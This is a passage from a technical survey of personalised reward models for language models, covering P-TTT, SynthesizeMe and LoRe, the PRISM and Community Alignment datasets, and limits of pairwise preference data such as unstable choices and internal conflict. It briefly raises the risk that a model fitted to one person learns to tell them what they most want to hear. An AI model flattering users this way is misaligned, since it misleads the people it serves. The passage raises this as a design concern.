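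$$\eta\, v\,\big(k_i^{+}\cdot k - k_i^{-}\cdot k\big)$$

to the layer's output. The answer's score therefore rises if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, and falls if the reverse is true. The update takes a single pass through the network, without the usual training procedure.

The labels determine the signs in this rule, and Wang and colleagues prove that, in a network with one such layer, reversing every past choice exactly reverses the change that the history makes to the gap between two scores. Suppose a network without any history scores answer A 0.2 higher than answer B, and a user's history raises that lead by 0.5, to 0.7. With the labels reversed, the history lowers the lead by 0.5, to −0.3, so the prediction flips to B. If the initial lead were 0.8, A would still be ahead by 0.3 after the reversal. In the experiments, P-TTT's flip rate was 77.81%, compared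 with 14.05% when the past choices were put in the prompt.

The update is crude. For the user with two choices, P-TTT adds her feature differences, (1, 0) and (−1, 2), to get (0, 2). It would predict that she picks the warmer letter in the new pair, but the fast weights can't reproduce her first choice because directness has cancelled out. This sum contains the same information as the average in Sun and colleagues' simplified network, which suggests that P-TTT could make the same kind of lasting error. A full network can partly avoid these problems by learning representations that suit the update.

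Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT with a shared reward model and seven other methods. Besides past choices in the prompt, VPL and MRM, these included PLUS, which puts a written summary of the user's tastes in the prompt, and GPO and SPL, which also encode past choices as personal representations. In-Place TTT uses fast weights but updates them to predict text instead of preferences. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over three runs:

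| Method | UF-P-2, Qwen | UF-P-4, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Qwen | UF-P-2, Llama | UF-P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 56.6 | 50.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
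| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 50.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| In-Place TTT | 50.3 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 49.5 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT scored highest in every column, beating the best rival by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Both parts of its design contributed. When the researchers kept the fast weights but updated them to predict text, Qwen's accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. Updating them at every word instead of once per answer lowered accuracy to 59.5%. P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting past choices in the prompt, which requires the network to process them again, and 6 to 10 times as fast as retraining the model for each user.

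Most of the other methods barely improved on the shared reward model. VPL's result is especially surprising because Poddar and colleagues reported gains of 10 to 25% over earlier methods on language tasks. Encoder collapse may explain the difference. The ranking also deserves some caution because Wang and colleagues' own method came first, although they used the original code for the rival methods and tuned them as the developers recommended.

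### What simulated users leave out

UF-P-2 has only two users, one who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty, and both appear in training and testing. A method therefore has to work out which quality the user cares about and then judge which answer has more of it. P-TTT's 75% accuracy shows progress on this problem. The table doesn't measure how well any of these methods would learn an actual person's preferences, because real people's standards aren't limited to these two.

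PersonalLLM has more variety, but each simulated user's preferences follow a weighted sum of shared reward functions, the same formula that LoRe, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, and MRM assume. A method that assumes this formula only has to find each user's weights. That doesn't guarantee success, since MRM reached only 58% and P-TTT did better without assuming the formula. But good results on PersonalLLM can't show that real people's preferences have this form, because the designers built it into the simulated users.

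The formula also cannot represent many people's preferences. The weights are never negative, so if all ten reward models prefer one answer to another, every simulated user must prefer it too. Simulated users differ only in how they weight the ten models, which were all trained to score answers for users in general. If all ten penalise a curt reply, for example, no simulated user can favour one.

The simulated users in Wang and colleagues' tests also choose without noise, always picking the answer with the higher score. Four past choices from such a user therefore contain more information than four from an annotator who sometimes changes their mind or finds two answers hard to compare.

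Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. The label-reversal test worked because Wang and colleagues knew exactly what each simulated user would prefer after the swap, which they couldn't have known with real people. If a method fails to recover a simple, consistent rule, it has a problem worth fixing. But success shows only that it can recover the kind of preferences its testers put in, and testing whether it would work for real people requires their own choices.

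## How well personal reward models predict real people

Testing a personal reward model on real people requires records of who made each choice. Researchers split each person's choices into what Lee and colleagues call a reference set, from which the model infers what the person likes, and a target set, which is kept for testing. The model's held-out accuracy is the share of target choices it predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 50% on average, but the more demanding baseline is a shared reward model, which makes the same predictions for everyone.

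### Datasets that record who chose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant filled in a survey, then held about six conversations, two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. For the rest of the conversation, they rated two answers at a time from the model whose answer they had rated highest. Researchers turn these ratings into pairwise comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the chosen one, so four ratings yield up to six pairs.

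*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset built with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn of a conversation, the annotator picked the best of four answers. Each pick gives three pairwise comparisons but doesn't rank the three losing answers. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly see where people disagree.

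| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | 5 |
| Form of judgement | Ratings of two to four answers | Best of four answers |
| Sets of answers judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median sets per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |

The comparisons in HH-RLHF, by contrast, came from only 115 annotators, and the public records don't show who made which choice.

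PRISM participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were much more divided about how important it is for a model to align with their values, rating this 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' choices varied too. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it was among the models that answered. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. The 45% figure alone is weak evidence for this, because participants wrote their own prompts and any model answers some prompts badly. A model that everyone liked best overall could still miss the top rating in most four-way comparisons. The better evidence is a group of 14 participants,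 seven religious and seven not, who asked almost the same question, whether God exists, and still differed in their preferences.

Zhang and colleagues measured variation in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. The fourth was a language model's default answer. They gave each person a score from 0 (always traditional) to 1 (always secular), and a similar score for survival values, which stress economic and physical security, against self-expression values. Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of these values.

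Some of that spread must be chance. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven per dimension if evenly divided. If someone picked at random among the three selected answers on seven prompts, their score would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Lasting differences between people are therefore somewhat smaller than the raw scores suggest.

### Why Community Alignment varied the answers

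Zhang and colleagues also gave the survey's prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the models' scores covered only 41% of the range of people's scores. This can narrow annotators' choices, because developers usually sample candidate answers repeatedly from one model or independently from several. For example, if a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice about healing. If the models never write the religious answer, no annotator can choose it, and no one can tell from the records who would have.

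On average across the 21 models, a set of four ordinary samples contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one answer with survival values 30%. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. In Community Alignment, each conversation opened with three answers produced this way and one default answer.

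One experiment tested whether varied answers help training by having GPT-4o relabel PRISM prompts as if it always favoured one value, such as tradition. Training on these labels barely changed a model's behaviour when the answers were ordinary, even when they were PRISM's originals from 21 models. With varied answers, fine-tuned models beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from varied answers, but doesn't measure how well it learns from people.

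Deliberately varied answers are unlike the two similar texts a user usually sees after regenerating an answer in a chatbot. A personal reward model that predicts choices between a religious and a secular answer may still fail to predict which of two similar answers the user will like.

### Accuracy on SynthesizeMe's benchmark

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared several personalization methods on real people's choices. Its benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants, each with at least five pairs before filtering. The researchers kept only prompts that a language model rated as open to personal taste, and only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. The median person has 7 pairs in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in the PRISM data, counting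 both reference and test choices. About half the people were used for testing, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM.

SynthesizeMe, their own method, turns a person's past choices into a prompt for an AI judge:

1. A language model guesses which answer the person chose and why, and the method keeps the reasoning behind correct guesses. It tries ten random selections of past choices and keeps the one that best predicts other choices set aside for this check.
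2. The model writes a short persona from that reasoning.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the search to select a few past choices as examples.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals, for methods built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, told nothing about the person | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
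| AI judge with running notes on the person | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 54.2 ± 1.2 |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| GPO (encoded past choices) | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 |
| VPL (latent vector) | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| PAL (ideal point) | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| Shared reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
| Shared reward model plus SynthesizeMe | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |

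Personal information helped the AI judge. But a shared reward model given no information about the person beat GPO, VPL and PAL by at least 6 points on PRISM and 11 on Chatbot Arena.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared model trained on all the available data, about 23,000 entries from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM, while the three personal methods had only the filtered part. The gap may therefore come from the extra data. The last two rows test personalisation better, since they differ mainly in whether the model received personas and examples. Adding them raised accuracy by 1.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 1.6 on the other, both within the margin of error. The Chatbot Arena test is too small to rule out a gain of several points. Fewer than a fifth of the Chatbot Arena training entries came with a SynthesizeMe prompt, so the model had little chance to learn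 to use one. A large gain looks unlikely on PRISM.

Stronger AI judges also made many errors. Without personal information, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 68.1% of the time on Chatbot Arena but only 56.5% on PRISM. With SynthesizeMe, it was right 66.4% and 57.8% of the time, in one run each. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google may have trained the model on the public Chatbot Arena data. Newer models may do better.

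The personas were fairly generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched these statements. Personas written by the largest Llama model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time.

### Larger gains from low-rank models

*LoRe*, which gives each person a few weights on shared reward functions, reports a much larger advantage. One test used 1,286 PRISM participants. Half supplied the data for learning the shared functions, and the other 643 were new users with an average of 3.87 reference choices each. Another test used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, with 20 workers for training and 20 new ones who supplied 50 choices each. The table gives percent accuracy on the new people. The ± figures are standard deviations over 20 random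 splits, so they are not directly comparable with the intervals above.

| Method | PRISM | Summaries, 100 choices per training worker | Summaries, 150 choices per training worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 61.0 ± 1.2 | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 64.3 ± 1.3 |
| VPL | 58.2 ± 1.2 | 62.1 ± 1.4 | 62.7 ± 1.2 |
| PAL | 59.0 ± 1.2 | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 1.2 |
| LoRe | 71.0 ± 1.0 | 66.2 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.1 |

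In both studies, VPL and PAL predicted new people's choices on PRISM no better than a shared model. PAL correctly predicted 70.8% of further choices by participants in its training data, so its difficulty was inferring a new person's preferences from about four choices.

The studies disagree about whether any personal method beats a shared model, and the strength of the shared model probably explains part of this. Ryan and colleagues' shared model was a whole language model adapted to tens of thousands of comparisons, while the one in the LoRe tests was a single linear layer on top of a frozen reward model. In the tests on summaries, fifty more choices from each worker in the training set raised the shared model's accuracy by 4.3 points and cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4. These workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each, so a developer could have trained the shared model on far more.

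The 10-point lead on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per person. Testing each new user with somebody else's weights would help explain it. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the lead would come from fitting people in general better. If it fell back to 61%, the weights would contain information about individuals. He and colleagues ran a similar check with AI judges and found that an annotator's own examples helped only slightly more than other people's.

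Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether 28 volunteers preferred answers adapted to them. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate how much weight the volunteer gave to each of several reward functions learned from simulated users. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer, who didn't know that the task had changed. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

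This is a win rate against GPT-4o and can't be compared with held-out accuracy. It is the more useful measure of whether personalisation pleases people, though the adapted answers might also have pleased other volunteers. If all 420 choices had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 points. The reported margin is about twice that, so personalisation may have worked much better for some volunteers than for others. The same researchers also report results on PRISM, but they used annotations generated by language models because too few participants had judged the same answers.

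Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) got a much weaker result in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. They divided 21 of the Reddit summary workers into two groups by how similar their choices were, and trained a reward model for each group. These workers came from a pool with about 2,000 training comparisons per worker. The group models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. The paper gives no margin of error. It also doesn't report the shared model's accuracy for each group, so one group may simply have been easier to predict. All three figures are far below the 60% to 67% in the LoRe tests on the same kind of data, which suggests that the underlying model had learned little about summaries.

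### What limits the score

Even a perfect model of a person can't predict every choice if that person sometimes chooses differently when asked again. Suppose someone reverses 15% of repeated choices, and every pair is equally hard for them. If they pick their usual favourite with probability p, the earlier formula for repeated choices gives

$$2p(1-p)=0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{1-0.30}}{2}\approx 0.918$$

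The best possible model always predicts the usual favourite and is right 91.8% of the time.

The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few pairs. Suppose a person always makes the same choice on 70% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 30%. They again reverse 15% of repeated choices, since half of the random choices come out differently the second time. The best possible model predicts all of the consistent choices and half of the random ones, so its accuracy is 85%. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs, a reversal rate of 15% puts the ceiling between 85% and 91.8%. A model with 71% accuracy is therefore 14 to 21 points below the ceiling, although it is 29 points below 100%.

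The 15% figure is an illustration. Measuring the real figure for a dataset would require people to make the same choices more than once. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating answers on a slider takes more effort than choosing between them and adds some noise to each person's ratings. Ryan and colleagues left out pairs of answers that a participant had rated almost equally, which should remove many of the near-random choices.

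The more pairs in a benchmark that nearly everyone agrees on, the less a personal model can gain over a shared one. Suppose people always choose consistently, everyone agrees on 80% of pairs, and lasting differences in taste split them 60 to 40 on the rest. The best possible shared model predicts 92% of choices correctly (the 80% plus 60% of the remaining 20%), so a perfect personal model can add only 8 percentage points. If the benchmark contains only the disputed pairs, the shared model scores 60% and the possible gain is 40 points. Results from benchmarks with different mixtures of agreed and disputed pairs therefore can't be compared directly.

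This is why Ryan and colleagues selected pairs that divided AI judges, but these pairs don't necessarily divide people. A shared reward model still predicted 62% to 71% of people's choices on them correctly, depending on the dataset and model size, so many of the pairs probably had an answer that most people preferred.

The small number of choices per person limits what a model can learn about someone. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe's accuracy with the largest Llama model rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, over a range from 2 to 15. Having so few choices also makes it hard to tell whom a method serves well. If a person has four test choices, a model's accuracy for that person can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so researchers report averages over hundreds of people. An average gain of 3 points could mean that predictions improve slightly for everyone, or that they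 improve a lot for some people and get worse for others.

Community Alignment has a median of 67 judgements per person, which should help with both problems. Movva and colleagues found a gain of only about one percentage point on this dataset, but they personalised the weight of just one feature.

### Groups as stand-ins for individuals

A developer who has few choices from each person might use demographic groups instead, as age or country takes one question to find out. Ryan and colleagues tested this on PRISM by giving AI judges each participant's demographic details. The table shows accuracy in percent for three sizes of Llama, with 95% intervals of about ±1.2 points:

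| Information given to the judge | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographic details | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Best version of SynthesizeMe | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics. This holds for the two larger models, but the smallest did better with demographics, perhaps because it couldn't use a persona well. None of the demographic scores is far above 50%.

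A weak result could be due to the AI judge applying crude stereotypes, but the variation within groups suggests that group membership itself is a poor predictor of individual preferences. In the five-country survey, people in each country were spread over all four combinations of values, so nationality is little help in predicting which answers someone will prefer. This can be true even when groups differ on average. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer the blunt refusal letter from the earlier example. The gap is 20 points, but someone who predicts each person's choice from their country will be right only 60% of the time. If the countries are the same size and a blunt choice counts as 1 and a warm one as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The difference between the countries accounts for 0.01 of that, or 4%, and differences among people in the same country account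 for the other 96%.

PRISM also shows real differences between groups. For example, older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did. Of the estimated links between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Preferences for models also varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these shifts in ranking may be due to chance, because PRISM's rankings were also unstable when based on random samples of 100 people.

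Groups are more useful for deciding whom to ask. Kirk and colleagues simulated having 100 people choose one model for everyone in the US sample. When all 100 were men, the population as a whole was worse off than when the 100 were representative. When all 100 were white, the population did at least as well on average, but non-white participants did worse. A developer would have to check results by group to find that loss, because the average doesn't show it. This check works even if members of a group want different things.

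### The case for personal alignment

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, June 2026) argues for replacing the shared reward model, because training on everyone's preferences together serves an average user who may not exist. A majority of 60 to 40 can decide the model's style for everyone, as with the refusal letters, and the problem grows when people differ in several ways. With three independent splits of 60 to 40, a model that follows the majority each time fully suits only about 22% of people, because everyone else is in the minority at least once.

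Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to RLHF, but infers from it that every way of combining preferences favours some values over others. Personalisation, by contrast, could help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.

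That last claim depends on accurate personal models. VPL and PAL predicted new people's choices on PRISM less well than a shared model did, so a company that adopted them might serve both the majority and the minority worse. Gârbacea supports the claim with gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, but LaMP doesn't measure how well a model predicts choices between answers.

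One of the objections the paper answers is that preferences are too unstable to learn. It argues that some preferences, such as those about communication style, are fairly stable, and that models can learn how others depend on the situation. This is a good answer when a preference changes for a reason, such as the user being in a hurry. But better modelling can't remove reversals that happen by chance, and these set the ceiling calculated above.

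Privacy is a harder problem. Gârbacea warns that seemingly harmless preferences about style and content can reveal a person's political views, health or sexual orientation. The paper proposes collecting as little data as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. It also recommends federated learning, which trains on users' own devices without gathering their data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that one person's data barely affects the result. These techniques suit the part of a reward model that everyone shares. The personal part is useful only if it depends heavily on one person's choices, so noise that hides those choices would also make it less accurate. Keeping the personal weights on the user's device would avoid some of this conflict between privacy and accuracy.

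Personalisation could also narrow people's views. A model that learns which perspectives a user prefers may keep supplying them, making the user so comfortable with their current values that they never reconsider them. Ryan and colleagues raise the related concern that a model fitted to one person will learn to tell that person what they most want to hear. Gârbacea replies that shared models also narrow opinion, citing a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The proposed remedy is to satisfy preferences while maintaining a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Gârbacea adds that many users don't want to see only views they agree with, and that a system could learn this preference too. However, the system would have to ask, because a person's repeated choice of agreeable answers doesn't show whether they would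 like to be challenged more often.

For these reasons, Gârbacea argues for "bounded personalization", in which some behaviour stays the same for every user:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable people |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

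Under this principle, a system may adapt behaviour that mainly affects the user, but not behaviour that affects other people, facts or safety. A single answer can involve both. If the user from the earlier example asks whether to co-sign a friend's loan, their taste for short answers justifies cutting the advice to three sentences, but not leaving out the warning that a co-signer may have to repay the whole debt. The developer has to enforce this limit separately, because a user who keeps choosing answers without warnings trains their personal reward model to score such answers higher.

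Somebody must also decide where the limits lie. Gârbacea wants a transparent process whose results people can contest, much as legal systems set common rules for people with different values. Even if each person gets their own style and tone, setting the limits still means combining the views of people who disagree, with the same difficulties as finding one answer for everyone.

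## Whether one person's values fit a single score

Personal reward models stop one person's choices from overriding another's, but they still give each answer a single score for the person they serve. The argument for doing so is that enough comparisons will recover what that person wants. It depends on four premises:

1. The person can rank any two outputs.
2. The ranking is stable over time.
3. The person's wishes about a system's overall conduct divide into wishes about single cases.
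4. Apart from random noise, the person's choices reveal the ranking.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model how a person with several priorities that can conflict judges a decision rule, which is any automated rule that picks an output for each input, such as one that allocates kidneys or answers prompts. They prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are equivalent to a special case of their model in which every priority applies to each case separately and the person is never undecided. The proof doesn't show how often real people depart from these two conditions, so each condition needs its own test.

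### Conflict and indifference

Suppose a person must say whether an automated system should save their mother or 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley. If they believe both in saving as many lives as possible and in protecting their family, they may have no answer they could endorse. Flanigan and Si call this conflict. They distinguish it from indifference, in which a person may have no answer because nothing they care about is at stake, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

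Their model keeps the two apart by adding up the evidence for each option separately:

$$E_A=\sum_j w_j\max(d_j,0),\qquad E_B=\sum_j w_j\max(-d_j,0)$$

Here w_j is the weight of priority j, and d_j is how much better A is than B by that priority. If E_A + E_B is below some threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is above the threshold but the difference between E_A and E_B is small relative to it, the person is in conflict.

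Suppose someone gives candour and kindness a weight of 0.5 each and compares two pairs of letters refusing a loan. In the first pair, letter A is more candid by 0.8 and letter B is kinder by 0.7. In the second, the letters are almost identical, but A is more candid by 0.1.

| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt letter and warm letter | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
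| Two similar letters | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two scores. At a choice steepness of 10, it gives A a 62% chance of being chosen in both pairs, and training can then turn that slight preference into a near-certain choice of A. This does no harm when the letters are similar, but in the other pair, the person might have wanted the chatbot to show them both letters or ask about the friend.

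Equal scores mean that a person is indifferent between two options, so they can't represent someone who is torn. Suppose saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers had equal scores. The person would surely rather save 1,001 strangers than 1,000, so they would also choose 1,001 strangers over their mother. Yet someone who is torn at 1,000 is probably still torn at 1,001, and no set of scores can tie the mother with both groups while ranking 1,001 strangers above 1,000. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic case, a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country with no political freedom.

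When people have to choose, their choice shows what they would do under pressure, and an economist might say it also shows what they prefer. However, a reward model is trained on that choice as if it were the same sort of endorsement as one made without hesitation.

Some evidence suggests that people notice the difference themselves. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain 10 years of life and a patient without dependents who would gain 20, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." They found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, and on at least two of the three choices in 8 of them. But they counted hedging and self-correction as signs, so the figures show that people found the choices hard, but not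 that they had no ranking.

How well a single score represents a person's values depends on the request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade off their values in narrow matters such as groceries, travel plans and maths homework, where a single score is a reasonable summary. Most choices between chatbot answers are probably of this kind, though not those about leaving a marriage or moving a parent into care.

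### The same question for two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's rankings are stable by asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, future working hours and weight. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to spot. The results cover only the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

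The researchers measured stability as the share of showings on which a participant picked their own more frequent choice. Someone who picks one patient 8 times in 10 is 80% stable, and the minimum is 50%. On the three pairs designed to be easy, average stability was at least 99%. On the three controversial pairs it was lower:

| Split of all choices | Average stability | Average time for usual choice | Average time for the opposite choice |
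|---|---|---|---|
| 63 to 37 | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| 53 to 47 | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 72 to 28 | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

Participants went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the times they saw a pair. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, the figure was 5% to 10%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, slightly above the results for individual pairs. Some people always gave the same answer on the controversial pairs, while others chose each option almost equally often. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer on any repeated pair.

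These figures weaken the premise less than they may seem to. The averages and their spread imply that two of a person's answers to the same controversial pair differed about a fifth of the time. On the pair that split participants 53 to 47, two different people disagreed about half the time. Persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the gap between those rates, or about 0.6, so most of the split came from lasting differences between people. Participants saw each pair up to 20 times, so remembering their earlier answers may have inflated τ.

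Carelessness is an unlikely cause of the changes. Participants took longer over their unusual answers, and when a window asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Their answers were also more stable on pairs where a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gave the two patients very different scores. The model predicts this pattern for someone with a fixed ranking and some noise, but the pattern is only weak support for the model because the fit included the repeated answers, and inconsistent answers to a pair pull the two patients' scores together.

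Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. With a method that allows for non-linear rules, two models of the same participant agreed on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 89% for an artificial participant who applied one rule without error. The lower agreement could mean that people weighed the features differently on different days, but someone with fixed weights who chose noisily would also show lower agreement.

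People may be less consistent about chatbot answers than about kidney allocation, which is a grave matter with a few listed features. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where one answer had seemed much better. If every change were a reversal, even a perfect personal model could predict only 68% to 80% of choices like these 75, by the same reasoning that gave the ceilings for a 15% reversal rate. LoRe's 71% on PRISM would then look rather good. But ten people are too few for a firm estimate, and participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were smaller than a reversal.

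### Preferences that form during the question

Averaging many answers reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that the question itself creates. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises a classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

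Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Wu repeated the test with 50 annotators who compared chatbot answers. After some choices, a page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the annotator's choice, and asked why they had selected it. Annotators detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One annotator compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information".

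Wu concludes that the way developers collect choices shapes preferences and doesn't just add noise to the labels. The swap experiment on its own doesn't establish this, because annotators saw the swapped answer without the other one to compare it with, and someone can choose for good reasons and then forget an unfamiliar text. About 40% of annotators either detected at least one swap or described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, and some who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment is better evidence about explanations, because if people can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, a developer can't assume that an annotator's stated reason produced the choice.

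Shuffling the positions of answers removes the kind of position bias that Nisbett and Wilson found. Other influences, such as the wording of the task or the example an annotator has just read, are harder to remove this way. To account for those, a developer has to ask the question in several ways and check which preferences stay the same.

### Wishes about many cases at once

Some wishes are about a pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si discuss three of these: proportionality (each group should get its due share), egalitarianism (nobody should do too badly overall) and equal treatment (people who differ only in, say, race or sex should get the same decision). For such a wish, the right decision in one case depends on the decisions made in the others.

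Suppose a system assigns two food deliveries, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, to either the North or the South shelter. A volunteer mainly wants both shelters to get something, which has a weight of 0.9. She is also slightly fond of North, which has a weight of 0.1. There are four possible rules:

| Monday | Tuesday | Both shelters get food (weight 0.9) | Share to North (weight 0.1) | Total value |
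|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a developer asks her only where Monday's delivery should go. Fairness favours, by a full point, whichever of North and South doesn't get Tuesday's delivery. She doesn't know which that will be, so if she gives the two possibilities equal weight, they cancel, and her fondness for North decides her answer. When the developer asks about Tuesday, she answers North for the same reason. The developer concludes that she wants North both times and builds a rule worth 0.10 to her, when two of the other rules are worth 0.95.

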